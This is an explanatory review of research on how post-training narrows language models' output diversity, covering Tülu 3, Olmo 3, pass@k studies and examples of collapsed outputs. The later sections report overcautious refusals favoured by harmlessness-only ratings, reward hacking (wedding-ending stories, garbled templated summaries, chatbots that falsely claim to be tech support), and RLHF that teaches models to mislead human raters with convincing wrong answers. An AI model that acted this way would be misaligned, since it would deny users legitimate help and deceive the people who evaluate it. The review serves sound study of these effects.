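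The dispute over text-davinci-003 depended on this difference. The variety of finished answers is the relevant measure of mode dropping, but token entropy can still show where in an answer the model puts nearly all its probability on one token.

### Poems after each stage of Tülu 3

Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias, measured the diversity of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's output after each stage of its tuning. They asked the model to continue poems and drew 30 continuations of each. Their diversity score is the average embedding distance between continuations, expressed as a percentage.

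The base model's diversity score was 45.4%, which fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT therefore removed 54% of the base model's diversity, and DPO removed a further 22%. DPO's reduction was 48% of the diversity left after SFT, so the two stages were nearly equal in proportional terms.

The paper's own explanation does not easily account for this result. Typicality bias works through preference ratings, but more than half of the diversity was lost before preference training began. The bias could still explain the second drop. It could also have contributed indirectly to the first, because other AI models wrote most of the Tülu 3 examples, and developers had tuned many such models on ratings.

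Some of the variety lost in the first drop is not worth keeping. For example, a base model asked to continue a poem may drift into a reader's comment or a list of other poems, which counts as variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues note that a model needs SFT to follow instructions at all. The second drop is easier to interpret because both models being compared can already do the task.

### Three training lines from one base model

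Earlier studies disagree about which training stage reduces diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) notes that one study attributed repetitive stories to DPO, O'Mahony and colleagues attributed the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward-based step, and others attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT. The reasoning result comes from *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which found that as SFT made a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, the model quickly became less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Later reinforcement learning did not reverse this loss. These studies used different models, tasks and data, so they may all be right about their own cases.

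Karouzos and colleagues looked for the cause within one model family, Olmo 3. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the model after every stage. They measured the base model and the models produced by three training lines, 13 in all, each with 7 billion parameters.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think (3 models) | About 2.3 million worked solutions from two AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 200,000 pairs | Verifiable rewards, no KL penalty |
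| Instruct (3 models) | About 2.2 million direct answers from several sources, added on top of Think's SFT | About 260,000 pairs | Same method as Think |
| RL-Zero (6 models) | None | None | Applied directly to the base model, with different rewards for different models |

The 15 tasks cover summaries, programming, mathematics, factual questions, general instructions, stories and contested values. For most tasks, each model gave 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers removed that reasoning before measuring, so the scores apply only to the final answers.

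The next table shows how much of the base model's diversity, measured by embedding distance, each stage removed (−) or restored (+), in percentage points. The last column gives the share that the RL-Zero models kept on average.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 93% |
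| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100% |
| Contested values (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 95% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 | 76% |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 | 71% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 95% |

In the Think line, almost all of the loss occurred during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the examples, which came from only two AI models with similar ways of answering. SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so if the examples have little variety, the model's answers will also have little variety, even if the method works perfectly.

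In the Instruct line, SFT removed more diversity than DPO on nine of the 15 tasks, including stories, contested values and general instructions, where users are most likely to want variety. Karouzos and colleagues say this line collapses at DPO, which fits the news summaries but describes open-ended requests poorly.

The low sampling temperature does not explain the results. The researchers sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. The lower temperature reduced the base model's diversity by 11% on average, while SFT in the Think line reduced diversity by 62%.

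The choice of measure matters more. For stories, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model used a wider range of phrases to tell more similar stories. Counting only distinct n-grams would have made it look as if tuning had made the stories more diverse.

### What the Olmo 3 comparison leaves mixed together

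Comparing the Think and Instruct lines does not isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct line starts from the Think SFT model rather than the base model. The Think SFT model had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity, and the second round of SFT raised this to 62%. The "−38" in the table therefore combines a large loss and a partial recovery.

The recovery is good evidence that SFT does not always reduce variety, because the same method made a narrowed model more varied again when it used broader examples. But retraining a narrowed model may differ from training a fresh one, and nobody knows how much diversity the Instruct examples would have preserved if they had come first. The recovery was large for news summaries and factual questions but small for stories, and diversity fell further on WildBench, a collection of real users' requests.

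More varied answers were not always good. After the second round of SFT, an automatic judge preferred the model's news summaries to the reference summaries only 20% of the time, compared with 97% after the first round. DPO then raised the figure to 95% and removed most of the variety, much of which may have come from bad summaries. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program will output, DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity, but accuracy rose only from 32.4% to 32.9%. Karouzos and colleagues also separate the diversity lost by removing errors from the diversity lost among correct answers, and find that the balance between the two depends on the task.

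The effect of DPO depends on the model it starts from. It removed about a tenth of the remaining diversity in the Think line and more than a third in the Instruct line. The proposed explanation is that a model that is already narrow distinguishes little between the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, so DPO makes only small changes. However, the two lines also used different DPO pairs, and the study did not swap them to check whether the pairs caused the difference.

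The experiment also does not test the influence of human raters. Developers built the DPO pairs from AI models' answers and judgements, and the later reinforcement learning used automatic checks. DPO targets the same optimum as RLHF, so the diversity lost in the DPO stage is relevant to the preference objective, but it provides little evidence about typicality bias or other habits of human raters.

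Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether writing out the reasoning makes a Think model's final answers alike. When they made the Think models skip their reasoning, diversity recovered little for stories, contested values and general instructions, so the narrowness there comes from what the model learned and not from the format of its replies. For summaries, the finished Think model's diversity roughly doubled on all three data sets, but the summaries became much worse. Karouzos and colleagues concluded that diversity did not recover on any task, which their detailed results support for most tasks but not for summaries.

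### Reinforcement learning without example answers

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. This suggests that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity when SFT and DPO have not come first, though the stories may have stayed varied because the training barely changed them. The judge preferred the RL-Zero models' stories to the base model's about half the time, as one would expect if nothing had changed. These models also improved much less at school mathematics, solving between 50% and 61% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

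In one clear case, reinforcement learning improved a skill without narrowing the range of answers. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following explicit constraints, such as a word limit, improved its success rate on such prompts from 45% to 60%, and its answers to them became slightly more varied. Its success rate was still well below the 82% that the Instruct line reached.

Some RL-Zero models also lost much more diversity than the average. On general instructions, three of the six lost between 44% and 51% of the base model's diversity, which left them almost as narrow as the finished Think model. One of the three gave answers that the judge preferred to the base model's 77% of the time. Another lost nearly as much diversity, but the judge preferred its answers only 33% of the time. Two models that trained for longer lost almost no diversity. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow a model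 without SFT or DPO, and the outcome depends on the reward.

These runs had no KL penalty, so in theory they should have been able to collapse. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, without the penalty, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms inevitably lose diversity when a simple model chooses from a fixed list of options. The Think line nevertheless became slightly more varied during its reinforcement learning stage. The proof describes where training eventually leads, but developers stop after a limited number of steps. A larger embedding distance is also not the same as a more even spread over options.

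These results don't rule out RLHF as a cause of mode dropping, because automatic checks give all correct answers the same reward, whereas a reward model rarely scores two answers equally. Kirk and colleagues trained with a reward model and found a large loss of diversity.

### SFT on narrow and varied examples

Kirk and colleagues found that much of the narrowing came after SFT, whereas Karouzos and colleagues found that most of it came during SFT. The difference may be due to who wrote the example answers used in SFT. Thousands of Reddit users wrote the summaries in the first experiment, while two AI models wrote the solutions for Think. A model trained on the work of thousands of writers still has plenty of variety after SFT for RLHF to remove.

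The mathematics of SFT supports this reading. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures sameness by the probability that two answers to the same prompt match. It proves that the model's match probability can differ from that of the population behind the examples by at most the square root of the forward KL divergence, from the population to the model, which is what the SFT loss reduces. In the coffee example, two jokes from the base model match 30% of the time. If the SFT examples came from a population with the same match rate, and training brought the divergence down to 0.01, the model's jokes would match at most 40% of the time, so the tuned model's match rate of 79% would be impossible.

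The paper also tested the idea on real data by fine-tuning four models, already tuned to follow instructions, on people's solutions to programming problems. At the start, some of the models gave more repetitive solutions than people did, and others gave less repetitive ones. With more examples, both groups moved towards the human level of repetition.

The guarantee depends on how well the model predicts examples it wasn't trained on. A developer can lose it by training for too long, as OpenAI's 16 passes through the InstructGPT examples illustrate. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* suggests that large models tend to become overconfident during SFT, and it reports that a small model's solutions to school mathematics problems became less diverse as SFT went on. SFT can thus drop modes either because its examples lack them or because the model fits too few examples too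 closely.

A more direct test is to change the number of sources. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned models on AI-written text and found that text from diverse sources helped preserve the breadth of the models' output. This agrees with the advice of Karouzos and colleagues that developers who value variety should not rely on one or two AI models for their examples.

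Broader examples preserved more diversity in the Instruct line only temporarily. It entered DPO with 62% of the base model's diversity, compared with 38% for the Think line, but finished training with 34%, slightly less than the Think line.

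## Measurements that count only good answers

Some of the variety that tuning removes is error and rambling, so raw diversity scores may overstate what users lose. To find out by how much, researchers have measured variety among good answers only.

### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuned models combine information that base models spread over many answers into one longer answer. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat, on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. Each model answered each question five times, and GPT-4 rated the answers. To measure the similarity of two answers, they divided the number of word stems the answers shared by the number that appeared in either. The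 table gives the results for the controversial questions.

| Model | Helpfulness (1–5) | Similarity among its answers | Length relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Llama 2 base, with example answers in the prompt | 4.00 | 0.23 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.37 | 0.45 | 2.6 |

Lake and colleagues tested whether tuning had removed anything useful by comparing each Llama 2 Chat answer with five answers from the base model to the same question. They used GPT-4 to rate how much of each base answer's information the Chat answer covered and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with new information tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones contained little that the Chat answer lacked.

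The base model answered most of the controversial questions with either yes or no, while Llama 2 Chat presented both sides much more often. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

For questions whose answers can be combined, this is a good defence of tuning. It doesn't extend to jokes or stories, because one story can't replace five different ones. It also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were even more alike than Llama 2 Chat's, though they were less than a quarter as long. The helpfulness ratings may also favour the tuned model, since automatic judges tend to give higher ratings to answers that cover several interpretations. If GPT-4 gave a low rating to a short answer that committed to an unusual view, the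 test would count the loss of that answer as harmless.

Lake and colleagues also tried to make base models imitate tuned ones without training. When the prompt included well-chosen examples and a few hints about content, a base model's answers resembled the tuned model's about as closely as the tuned model's answers resembled each other. The base model could thus already give answers like the tuned model's, as one would expect if tuning mostly changes how often a model gives each answer.

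### Counting different programs that work

Programs allow a stricter test, because software can check whether a program runs and whether two programs do the same thing. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that specify the input but let the model decide what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on all the test inputs. Their score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

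By this measure, preference-tuned models did better than SFT models from the same family, by 0.77 standard deviations for DPO and reinforcement learning together and 2.49 for reinforcement learning alone. For DPO alone, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. By an ordinary embedding measure, the preference-tuned models were instead 1.86 standard deviations less varied than the SFT ones.

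The gain came from producing more valid programs. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models. Both results can hold at once. Suppose that in 32 attempts, an SFT model writes 10 valid programs, all different, and a preference-tuned model writes 20, of which 12 are different. The tuned model produces more distinct valid programs even though it repeats itself more. With several hundred attempts, the SFT model might overtake it.

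Shypula and colleagues applied the same idea to 100 creative writing prompts. An automatic judge rated each story's quality and the similarity of pairs of stories. The score for a pair was the product of its two quality ratings and the difference between the stories. They report that preference tuning raised this score 1.54 standard deviations above that of SFT, but the scores they list for individual models are hard to reconcile with that result. The table shows those scores for models tuned from Llama 3.1, averaged over three styles of prompt, on a scale of 0 to 100.

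| Model | Quality, 8B | Difference between stories, 8B | Quality-weighted variety, 8B | Quality-weighted variety, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama-Instruct | 28.6 | 51.0 | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Tülu 3, SFT and DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 | 18.5 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 | 18.1 |

The stages of the Tülu 3 recipe after SFT halved the diversity of the smaller model's stories but raised their quality by more than half, so the combined score hardly changed. The 70-billion-parameter model's combined score fell slightly. For the older Tülu 2 models, DPO raised the score a little at the smaller size and didn't raise it at the larger.

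The table supports the more modest claim that a tuned model can offer more usable variety than a base model, since all the Tülu 3 models scored higher than the base models. Llama-Instruct scored lower, so the benefit depends on how the model is tuned. The score also depends on a choice about how much quality should count. It multiplies by quality twice, so a set of similar but polished stories can score as high as a set of varied but rougher ones, even though a writer looking for ideas might prefer the varied set.

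### Separating removed errors from lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues, who traced the Olmo 3 models' loss of diversity stage by stage, also estimated how much of it came only from removing errors. They used six tasks on which software can check the answers. For each prompt, they calculated the average embedding distance among all 16 answers, then among only the correct ones. If tuning had only removed errors, the distance among correct answers would have stayed the same.

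Suppose tuning lowers the distance among all answers from 0.40 to 0.20, and the distance among correct answers from 0.30 to 0.18. The total drop is 0.20, and the drop among correct answers is 0.12. By this calculation, 60% of the total drop is real narrowing and 40% comes from removing errors.

| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following explicit constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
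| Mathematics (three data sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that each side of the argument is partly right, and that how much depends on the task. The order of the tasks is more certain than the exact percentages. The same calculation, applied to their averages for the base model and the finished Think model, gives about 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP.

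The HumanEval figure is probably too low. The distance among correct answers can be measured only for problems a model solved at least twice, and the base model succeeded in at most about 18% of its attempts. The problems it solved at least twice were probably the easiest, where working programs are likely to look alike whoever writes them. If so, the calculation misses any variety the base model would have shown on harder problems.

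The choice of measure matters here too. One measure designed for code compares the structure of programs and ignores their wording. By that measure, correct MBPP programs became much more alike, with their average distance falling from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for the finished Think model.

### What voting gains from variety

Narrowing among correct answers matters even when any correct answer will do, because many systems now sample a model repeatedly and combine the results. In majority voting, the software takes the most common final answer. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a vote over 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but it added only 0.4 points to the finished Think model's 93.0%.

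The Think model could have gained at most seven points, so it is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its written reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model, and the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were about twice as varied.

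Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to that variety, but the link is indirect, because a vote counts only final answers and every correct solution to an algebra problem has the same one. Voting helps when a model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. If a model is right in half its attempts at every problem and makes a different mistake each time it is wrong, the correct answer will almost always win the vote. A model that is always right on half the problems and repeats the same mistake on the rest has the same accuracy but gains nothing from voting. Knowing several methods helps a model avoid repeating the same mistake, because one method may solve a problem that another can't.

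Voting can also make results worse. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it lowered the accuracy of every model tested, including the base model. The most frequent answer was often the misconception.

### Verifiable rewards and success in many attempts

If software can recognise a correct answer, one success among many attempts is enough to solve a problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

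This measure can reverse the ranking of two models, as in this invented example with one easy and one hard problem:

| Model | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 3% | 16.5% | 99% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 56% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in real models trained with verifiable rewards. In their mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning started directly from the base model and rewarded only correct answers, so neither human ratings nor example answers could have caused the narrowing. The trained models did better with few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics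 benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for programming and for problems with images.

The loss also seemed to grow as training continued. In one run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts kept falling. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped a little, but it still did worse than the base model. Adding a small KL penalty barely changed first-attempt success and made success within 128 attempts much lower. In theory the penalty should preserve variety, but here it again failed to do so.

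A base model could do well at large k by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for five of the six 2024 competition problems they could judge. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though the sample is tiny. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) summarises work by other researchers, who argue that reinforcement learning improves the reasoning itself when valid steps count as well as the final answer.

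Most later work accepts that the reversal occurs and tries to explain it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes it to the kind of polarisation shown in the table, where the model becomes nearly certain to solve some problems and less likely to solve others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to small samples during training. If a model solves a problem 3% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 78% of the time. Training then has no correct solution to reinforce and may commit the model to a wrong approach. Concentrating on fewer approaches helps the model with easy problems, but it needs variety to solve problems at the edge of its ability.

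There is evidence that training can add successes as well as remove them. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made a notable fraction of them solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The paper describes the newly solved problems as ones the base model could not reach, which is too strong, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

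Liu and colleagues reported no reversal in 2025. With prolonged reinforcement learning, their trained model stayed ahead of the base model. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reconciles this with Yue and colleagues' results through a theorem. The base model must overtake the trained one if training lowers success across the hardest problems that the base model still occasionally solves, and otherwise it need not. These problems decide the outcome because both models solve everything else with enough attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that the result depends on how close the base model is to solving the task.

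As of October 2026, a loss at large k is common but not inevitable, and researchers still disagree about how often training produces new abilities. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the improvement in first-attempt accuracy into finishing more answers within the length limit, solving familiar problems more reliably, and solving problems that were previously out of reach. It finds that newly solved problems rarely account for the gain. However, the study judged which problems were within reach from eight attempts each, too few to show what happens with hundreds.

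The loss at large k is compatible with the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models having kept 93% of the base model's diversity. An average distance among 16 answers mostly reflects common answers. That average would barely change if a model lost an approach that used to appear once in a hundred attempts, even though that approach may be the only one that solves the problem.

### Emotional arcs and story openings

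Fiction has no test of correctness, so it is harder to estimate how much of the lost variety is harmless. The finished Think model's stories were much less varied than the base model's, but an automatic judge preferred them in 97% of comparisons. Because the stories improved as they became less varied, a diversity score weighted by quality can hide the loss of variety.

Measures of wording and meaning can also miss what a model's stories have in common. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, examines how feeling rises and falls over a story (its emotional arc) and what type of opening it has. Both became less varied during tuning, even with techniques designed to preserve diversity. Researchers had judged those techniques mainly by varied wording and embedding distance.

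Such a technique could succeed by those measures and still leave the stories alike. A story about a lighthouse keeper and one about a baker share few words and have different subjects, so their embeddings may be far apart. Both could still open with the weather and end in quiet reconciliation. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) makes a related criticism, that embedding distances can show a loss of variety without showing which narrative qualities disappeared.

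The workshop paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the preference data contain slight, implicit preferences for certain arcs and openings, which training exploits and amplifies. If so, a small difference in reward has again become a large difference in probability. The diagnosis also suggests that rewarding a model for varied subjects or vocabulary will not preserve variety in features that the diversity measure ignores.

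## What the surviving answers look like

Tuning can remove most of a model's answers and still leave good ones. Which answers remain depends on the reward, and a slightly flawed reward can favour very odd answers.

### One ending for every story

Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, has described an accident of this kind. The company trained a GPT model to write text that a sentiment predictor would score as positive. Training went too far, and the model's stories ended in a wedding party whatever the opening. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This is an anecdote, for which Christiano gave no counts, and the team tried only openings from a collection of fiction.

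The likely reason is that the predictor gave weddings a higher probability of being positive than other happy events. Suppose it gives a story that ends in a wedding a 99.9% probability of being positive, and a story that ends in a family reunion 98%. A reader would call both happy. But if the reward is the logarithm of the odds, the wedding story scores about 3 units higher. Suppose also that the untuned model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding and the rest with reunions. The formula for the target distribution then predicts that weddings end 2% of stories at β = 1, 29% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.2.

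The story's opening hardly affects the ending, because the predictor scores the text's mood, not how well the ending fits. Even if a gloomy opening made a wedding a thousand times less likely under the untuned model, weddings would still end 78% of the stories at β = 0.2. A reward for answering the user's request works differently, because the best answer depends on the request. text-davinci-002, the tuned GPT-3 model that produced the number 97 unusually often, had a different most common answer for each kind of prompt. Its answers to any one prompt were alike, but no single answer recurred across prompts as the wedding party did.

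Both a flawed reward and strong optimisation were necessary to produce the wedding parties. Positive sentiment is a poor measure of a good story, but with weaker optimisation the same predictor might have led to stories that were merely cheerful.

Training too hard against a reward model can also produce answers that look implausible. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) includes samples from a summarising model that was deliberately overtrained. Its summaries all followed one template and contained misspellings such as "postponees" and "thoghtwise". No sensible rater would choose these, so they must come from errors in the reward model. Tuned models give plausible answers only if training stops while the reward model's scores still roughly match human judgement.

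### Rhymes and familiar jokes

With more moderate training, the surviving answers tend to be ones a rater can easily approve. Sawicki and colleagues (2023) asked several versions of GPT, including GPT-4, for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who is famous for verse that doesn't rhyme. Most of the results rhymed and had four-line stanzas. Even with 17 example poems in the prompt, only about a quarter of the results departed from that form.

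One suggested explanation is that rhyming poems win more comparisons because anyone can recognise a rhyme, but few raters feel able to judge free verse. OpenAI has not published the ratings, so this is a guess. Early users of Anthropic's Claude reported that it could write poetry in many styles, so tuning on feedback does not always push a model towards rhyme.

ChatGPT also repeated familiar jokes. In 2023 researchers collected 1,008 jokes from it, and more than 90% were the same 25 jokes. The researchers had no access to the untuned model, so they could not tell how much of the repetition came from tuning.

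### The same sentences in the same order

Longer answers can repeat a whole outline. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base models and their tuned versions. They limited the base models more tightly to likely tokens, so both sets of answers had about the same overall variety of wording. The tuned models still repeated long passages far more often. On average, the most common 10-gram appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers to a prompt, and about a quarter of the answers shared a 25-gram, roughly a whole sentence.

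Li and colleagues then used software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences to line up the 100 answers. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that at least 20% of the answers contained at the same point. When the prompt asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all of the tuned model's answers contained the same anchor spans in the same order, with different wording in between. Across prompts, the overlap was greatest near the beginning and the end. The base model's answers had no common outline. An overall count of distinct n-grams would miss the tuned model's shared outline, because the varied passages between the spans raise the count.

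Li and colleagues suggest that the spans work as a plan. One badly chosen token can send the rest of a base model's text off course. If each token had a 0.1% chance of doing so, 39% of 500-token answers would go wrong. A model avoids much of this risk if it keeps returning to passages it can reliably continue. In line with this, the tuned models gave their most likely next token an average probability of almost 0.9 when continuing their own text, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On human-written text, the tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models.

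This may explain why each answer is predictable once it has begun, but not why all the answers follow the same plan. A model could pick one of ten good outlines at random in its first sentence and then follow it just as reliably. Mode dropping better explains the shared outline, and it can happen even if the raters make no mistakes. If one outline is slightly better than the others and the raters notice, a small β is enough to make it nearly universal.

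Li and colleagues also found that the tuned models were worse than their base models at predicting other people's text, including chat conversations. The gap remained after they trained both kinds of model further on the same text. This suggests that tuning does more than lower the probability of some answers, which a little extra training could reverse. But the comparison covers the whole tuning process, so it can't show which stage caused the damage.

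### Back to the usual answer

text-davinci-002 often returned to the same closing sentence after a researcher changed words partway through its reply, but OpenAI had not used reinforcement learning on that model. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, found similar behaviour in Llama 2 Chat, which Meta did tune with RLHF.

Mohammadi prompted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and its chat version with "Grace Hopper was", referring to the American computer scientist, and collected 200 continuations from each at temperature 1. On a similarity measure that gives more weight to unusual words, the chat model's continuations averaged 0.35 and the base model's averaged 0.16. The chat model's continuations formed four clusters on a two-dimensional map, which Mohammadi takes to mean that the model has only four ways of describing Hopper. Such maps can create or hide clusters,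 so the number of clusters is less reliable than the difference in similarity.

Mohammadi then took one of the chat model's usual descriptions, changed "She was" to "She was not" at the start of the second sentence, and let the model continue. The first few tokens after the change had low probabilities. The model finished the altered sentence, then went back to one of its usual descriptions, and the probabilities rose again.

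Mohammadi compares this to an agent that has already decided what to say. A simpler explanation is that tuning has made one continuation very likely after almost any text about Hopper, so a single strange sentence has little lasting effect. The demonstration is only one example, but it shows that a model can return reliably to an answer that contains an error. The description gives Hopper's birthday as 9 November 1906, but she was born on 9 December.

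In another test, each model invented 100 customers and wrote their reviews of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the base model's reviews ranged from −0.75 to +0.97, while nearly all of the chat model's were close to +1. Many of the chat model's reviews repeated phrases such as "highly recommend" and "game changer". They were also about four times as long as the base model's, and long reviews reach the top of the scale more easily because the scoring program adds up the sentiment of individual words and compresses the total to fit the scale. But length can't explain why almost none of the chat model's customers disliked the machine.

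A company that tested a product idea on these customers would get only positive reviews. Each review might be a good answer by itself, and the lack of variety is visible only in the whole set. Standard RLHF scores answers one at a time, so even careful raters could not have penalised it.

### Refusals, apologies and platitudes

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) describes what a collapsed chatbot tends to write. Its method replaces reinforcement learning with repeated selection. The language model writes a batch of answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that answer before the cycle repeats. Some of the paper's models ended up repeating themselves, most commonly by refusing with an apology, falsely claiming to work in technical support at a large technology company, or ending every answer with irrelevant platitudes.

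Like the wedding party, these answers fit almost any prompt. The training prompts probably favoured refusals, since two-fifths of them came from data sets about harmful requests, which are often best refused.

Mukobi and colleagues compared two SuperHF training runs that differed only in whether they included a KL penalty. The run without the penalty reached a slightly higher reward, but its answers to different prompts became very similar. With the penalty, the answers stayed almost as varied as the untuned model's. Kirk and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty failed to preserve variety in RLHF, but the two results are compatible. SuperHF uses a forward KL penalty and a different training method, and Kirk and colleagues measured variety among answers to the same prompt.

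Refusals have an advantage when raters judge only harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to bleach a shirt is useless but can't hurt anyone, whereas some raters may see a danger in the real answer. Suppose the reference model answers the question 90% of the time and refuses 10%, and these raters choose the refusal in 55% of comparisons. At β = 0.05, the target refuses 86% of the time. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who collected the HH-RLHF comparisons, reported that their models gave evasive answers.

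Adding ratings for helpfulness solves the problem for innocent questions. If half the comparisons concern helpfulness, and the answer wins 90% of those, it wins about two-thirds of all comparisons and the refusal almost disappears. Borderline questions are harder because a small β makes the change from answering to refusing abrupt. With the same helpfulness ratings, the target refuses 10% of the time if the harmlessness raters choose the refusal in 90% of comparisons, 45% of the time if they choose it in 95%, and 80% of the time if they choose it in 99%. A reward model that slightly overestimates the danger of a question, perhaps because the question asks how to "kill" a computer program, can therefore shift the target from usually answering to usually refusing.

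The caution in these examples comes from what developers ask raters to judge and from the choices raters see, not from rater mistakes. If the only choices are a full answer and a refusal, raters cannot favor a reply that gives the safe information and leaves out the dangerous part. Suppose developers add such partial answers, and harmlessness raters split evenly between a partial answer and a refusal, while helpfulness raters choose the partial answer 90% of the time. The partial answer then wins 70% of all comparisons with the refusal, which at β = 0.05 multiplies its odds against the refusal by more than 20 million.

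Rewarding safe partial answers should therefore reduce refusals sharply, provided the reference model sometimes gives them. It would not make the model's replies more varied, because one kind of reply would replace another as the most common.

Hedging can spread in a similar way to refusing. text-davinci-002 gave almost the same "no one answer" reply to "Are AIs real?" and many similar questions as it gave to the question about bugs. It may have learned the reply from examples about controversial subjects, where it offends nobody, and then applied it to any question of a similar form. If so, the examples could have been sensible and the raters right to approve them.

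### Convincing wrong answers

Raters can only reward answers that look right to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether tuning makes a model more accurate or only more convincing, using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers applied RLHF to it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general comparisons of chatbots. In the second task, another model of the same size wrote programs. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

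People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes for each judgement. For the programs, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run the code. RLHF barely improved correctness in any of the three experiments, but people approved more of the outputs from after RLHF than from before.

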